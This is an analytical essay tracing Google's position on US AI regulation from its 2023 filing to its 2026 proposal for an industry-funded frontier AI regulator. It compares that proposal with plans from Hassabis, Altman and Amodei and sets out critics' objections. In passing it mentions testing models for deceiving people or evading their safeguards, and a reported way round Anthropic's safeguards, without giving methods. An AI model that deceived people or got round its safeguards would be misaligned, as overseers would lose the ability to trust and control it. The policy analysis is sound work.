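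Goodman also wanted NIST to lead work on standard disclosures about AI systems. She called the creation of the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST in February 2024 an important step and suggested that Congress fund it. These recommendations would have strengthened NIST as a hub but not given it the power to enforce rules.

However, she did not think existing agencies were ready. Some lacked the expertise in AI and its social effects to define and apply accountability measures, and she thought agencies would probably need more capacity and possibly new legal powers. She also found risks that cross sectors, both in foundation models and in specialised systems that people use in unintended settings. She therefore thought the government needed cross-sector capacity, including the capacity to regulate foundation models.

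That capacity could go well beyond the advice Google wanted from NIST. Goodman described a "baseline plus" approach, in which all AI systems would meet common requirements and riskier systems would meet additional ones. The central body or bodies could help write the common requirements. They could also keep national registries of high-risk systems and audits, collect reports of AI incidents, and review or certify some systems and models before release.

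She recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. But she warned that compulsory audits for all such systems might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was immature, so some requirements might have to wait. She thought making companies prove their claims before release could slow them down a little, giving accountability measures time to catch up.

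The NTIA did not decide whether AI needed a new regulator, the question that had divided the companies. It wanted cross-sector capacity "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies", so the government could follow its advice by expanding NIST, giving another agency new powers or creating the regulator Microsoft wanted. It also did not settle whether the most capable models should need a licence. Goodman noted OpenAI's and Microsoft's licensing proposals but called only for "additional consideration" of certification before release for certain high-risk systems and models. Certification would amount to a licence if developers needed it to release a model and an agency could refuse it. Goodman did not say which agency, if any, should have the power to refuse.

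## Did Google keep to this position?

Google repeated its 2023 position almost unchanged for two years. In June 2026 it still wanted existing laws and agencies to deal with most AI, but it proposed a new regulatory body for frontier models.

### Existing agencies again, in 2024 and 2025

Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, compared AI to engines and electricity. He argued that the United States has no "Department of Engines", so it should "make every agency an AI agency". Two of his seven principles, on empowering existing agencies and on the hub-and-spoke model, restate the 2023 filing. Another is that regulators should focus on what AI systems produce and the harm it does, and leave the underlying computer science alone.

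The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules, replied two weeks later with its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). The group accepted the hub-and-spoke model on condition that the hub had real regulatory authority. It ruled out NIST as the hub because it believed NIST did not want to become a regulator. It was happy for the Federal Aviation Administration to oversee AI that flies aircraft, but was more worried about a single model that can act as a therapist, an investment adviser and a pharmacist. It argued that dividing oversight of such a model among 20 agencies would produce 20 sets of rules, and that none of the agencies would understand the technology well.

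The group also thought that focusing on outputs could mean acting too late. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has harmless outputs, but similar methods could help someone design a poison. The group therefore wanted outside auditors to check training runs that use $100 million of computing power.

In March 2025 Google sent the White House comments for its planned AI Action Plan. Google recommended a risk-based approach to AI applications "based on existing regulations". It also asked the federal government to override state rules on developing frontier models, which it called "a chaotic patchwork". In its published summary of the comments, Google suggests working with industry and allied countries on tests for frontier risks, but does not propose a federal regulator to replace the states. Overriding state law would by itself have left frontier developers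 with fewer rules.

### What had changed by June 2026

By mid-2026 the federal government was intervening in the release of individual models. President Trump had scrapped the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, but in June 2026 he signed an order that called for a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. That month the government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, after Amazon reported a way round their safeguards. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same controls, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly in July after testing with the Commerce Department.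 The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved that release. In early August it invited AI companies to review its new framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

Google published its own plan on 25 June. A month later, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, asked Google's Kent Walker on a podcast why anyone should take this proposal more seriously than Google's earlier ones (Frazier and Walker, 2026, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*). Walker answered that it was time to "break the stalemate" between those who wanted no regulation and those who wanted heavy regulation. He said AI tools were becoming more powerful and people needed reasons to trust them. He added that a law can stay fixed for years, while new models appear every few months.

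Walker's last point is a good argument for a body that can rewrite its own standards quickly, but it applied in 2023 too. The growth in AI capabilities probably explains more of the change in Google's position. Google's paper cites recent advances in cybersecurity and biology, and its 2023 plan had no obvious regulator for the dangers in those fields. The government's improvised interventions had also given every frontier developer a reason to want predictable rules.

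### The FARO proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) divides AI into two groups. One is "widely deployed" AI, such as chatbots and other applications that run on less capable models. For this group, Google still wants the government to rely on existing law and amend it where necessary, but it also asks for some new requirements. For example, Congress would require AI services to watermark the media they generate, and chatbots would have to show crisis resources to users who ask about self-harm. The watermarks Google recommends include its own, SynthID.

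For the other group, frontier models, Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervisor. It bases the proposal mainly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions.

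Industry funding would let the FARO pay market salaries to AI specialists. The government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded NIST's AI Safety Institute, had an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year. So Google is right that the government is short of expertise. But $84 million is a small sum for Congress, which could also raise it through a compulsory fee on developers.

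A developer would deal with the FARO in roughly this order:

1. It becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. At first, that could mean a model whose training took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure Google takes from other regulations and considers a poor measure of risk. NIST or the FARO would soon replace it with a test of capability, such as whether the model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
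2. It publishes a safety framework of its own. This sets out levels of risk and the precautions for each, how the company protects unreleased models from theft, and what it will do if something goes wrong.
3. Before it releases a materially new frontier model, it attests to the FARO that it has followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing.
4. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company has kept to its framework. The company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finishes the report, which then goes to the FARO in confidence.

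Google calls these annual audits "procedural". A company whose framework promises two days of testing for hacking ability would pass by testing for two days, even if a skilled attacker would need a week to find out what the model can do. Google proposes to address this by later moving to "substantive" audits, in which auditors would judge the models themselves against standards the FARO had adopted, but it gives no date for the change.

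It is also unclear how much of this a company could refuse. Walker (2026) described the audits as voluntary in his post announcing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Yet the paper likens the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". A veto over the FARO's rules would not let the agency block a model. Google proposes no penalty for a false attestation and does not say whether the FARO could stop a release. This vagueness is common in the industry. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared recent statements by five developers, including Google, in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules".

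### Compared with the 2023 filing

| | 2023 filing | 2026: widely deployed AI | 2026: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Sector regulators, using central guidance | Congress and existing regulators, mostly through existing law | The FARO, under a federal supervisor |
| Who enforces them | Sector regulators | Existing authorities | The FARO, with help from outside auditors |
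| What triggers oversight | Use of AI in a regulated field | A specific harm from an application | Developing a frontier model |
| What NIST does | Advises the sector regulators | No role specified | May define a frontier model |

Google's view of how to regulate most AI changed little between the two documents. However, in 2026 Google leaves out the central advisory hub and names NIST only as one of two bodies that might write the test for a frontier model.

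Google's position on frontier models has changed a lot. The FARO would write the kind of "upstream rules" that Google objected to in 2023, because they would apply to a model before its release, whatever industry later used it. Google still doesn't want regulators to regulate the science, and a capability test is consistent with that because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how the developer built it. But Google now accepts that some models need checking before they cause any harm, as the Center for AI Policy had argued in 2024.

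The 2026 plan therefore narrows Google's 2023 position. Google now argues for relying on existing regulators only for AI below the frontier. Walker had left room for this in his 2023 interview, and a FARO is not a "Department of AI". Still, the companies had disagreed about frontier AI in 2023, so Google conceded the main point in dispute, though not that a government agency should run the system.

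Google also softened its tone on state law. It still wants the federal government to lead on national security, but the 2026 paper mentions its support for state laws that require frontier safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more demanding version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. (He stepped down three weeks later; Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.) The essay also proposed an industry-funded body like FINRA under federal oversight. Hassabis wrote in his own name, so the essay is weaker evidence of company policy than the white paper.

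The main difference is that Hassabis's body would test models from the start. Developers would share each frontier model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. In time it would write secret tests, so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would apply this to foreign and open models too, and exempt all models below the frontier. He also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

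Requiring a pass amounts to requiring a licence. OpenAI had by then moved away from licensing, so the position of the head of Google's AI laboratory was closer than OpenAI's to the licensing Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023.

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published plans that year. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the three. All of them wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all wanted the United States to take the lead. They differed over who should have the final say:

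- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day. His plan included compulsory outside audits covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Coin Insider reported.
- Altman proposed an international forum under American leadership, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.
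- Hassabis would give the decision to a private body under federal supervision, and only after a voluntary period.

The voluntary period has an advantage, because nobody yet knows which tests are reliable and a bad compulsory test could keep a safe model off the market, but a developer could ignore the results in the meantime. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have much more dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities. On that forecast, the voluntary period would have to be short. He called the government's action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" and hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026.

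Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026), although his company had asked for a government licensing agency in 2023. Within three days, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

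### Objections to the FARO

The most obvious worry is regulatory capture. Gondwe, a media scholar at the University of Alabama, points out that the companies under regulation would help pay for the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He is also uneasy that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator must sometimes delay a model because the evidence is incomplete, and this wording would let a company argue that any delay helps China. He wants a public-interest majority on the board, legally required funding with an independent administrator, published summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies.

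Google's proposals only partly meet these conditions. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent board members, which is close to Gondwe's first demand, though an independent AI scientist may not see the public interest as a consumer group would. Google disagrees that audits should be published, arguing that confidentiality protects trade secrets and hides security weaknesses from people who could exploit them. That justifies withholding some details but not a summary, without which the public would have to trust the FARO's assurance that its members were behaving properly.

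Frazier put the same worry to Walker, asking whether this was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat" against competitors. He also raised the opposite danger, that the FARO could become a slow government agency, since the Securities and Exchange Commission has gradually tightened its control of FINRA. Walker agreed that these were the right questions. He said the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but thought the essential thing was for people at the cutting edge of the field to write the standards. Many of those people work for Google and its rivals, so his answer leaves the worry about a moat unresolved.

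Frazier also asked whether such a body would be constitutional. American courts have generally let private organisations help regulate an industry as long as a government agency keeps the final say. The federal supervisor may therefore be a legal requirement as well as a safeguard.

Another objection concerns small developers. Axios observed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Google can answer that only frontier developers would have to join, and few small firms can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That answer is convincing for the first few years, but Google wants to replace the threshold with one based on capability, and Walker told Frazier that smaller models are becoming more capable. A start-up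 that cheaply trained a model with serious hacking ability would then face the same duties as Google. It probably should if the danger is the same, but it would need help with the cost.

Gondwe's broadest criticism is that Google's plan sets up a new institution for cyberattacks and weapons but leaves other harms to existing law, which usually requires a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible. He gives the example of a local newspaper that loses visitors and advertising income because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, even though no one has clearly copied an article. When managers use software to rank applicants and assign shifts, workers can likewise lose power without any single unlawful decision.

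In the white paper, Google replies that different risks need different rules, and that Congress can update old laws when evidence of harm appears. A FARO staffed by weapons and security experts would indeed be poorly qualified to assess newspaper revenues. But Gondwe's example involves search, which would still have no specialised regulator.

He also objects to Google's hope that other countries will automatically accept models the FARO has verified. This would spare them the cost of repeating the tests, but it could also commit them to an American standard that gives little weight to problems such as a model working badly in their languages. Walker told Frazier that American and international standards could develop in parallel, and that other countries could sign up once the leading companies had shown that the system worked.

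### From September to December 2026

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. It was provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed a new regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

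The new body would write standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and no one had set out any enforcement powers. In the white paper, a federal supervisor separated a FARO from plain self-regulation. The new body would have no such supervisor, so Gondwe's worry about capture applies more strongly to it. Google seems to have accepted it as second best.

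The White House meanwhile took up the idea of outside audits. At the end of September, Google and five other companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. In December, the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Google may therefore have outside auditors before a FARO exists to receive their reports.

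Some members of Congress wanted a government regulator instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a new regulator within the Commerce Department, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would let the government block dangerous models. Google had wanted federal law to override state laws in 2025, but none of the three would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before the release of any advanced model, much like the licensing that OpenAI and Microsoft had supported in 2023.
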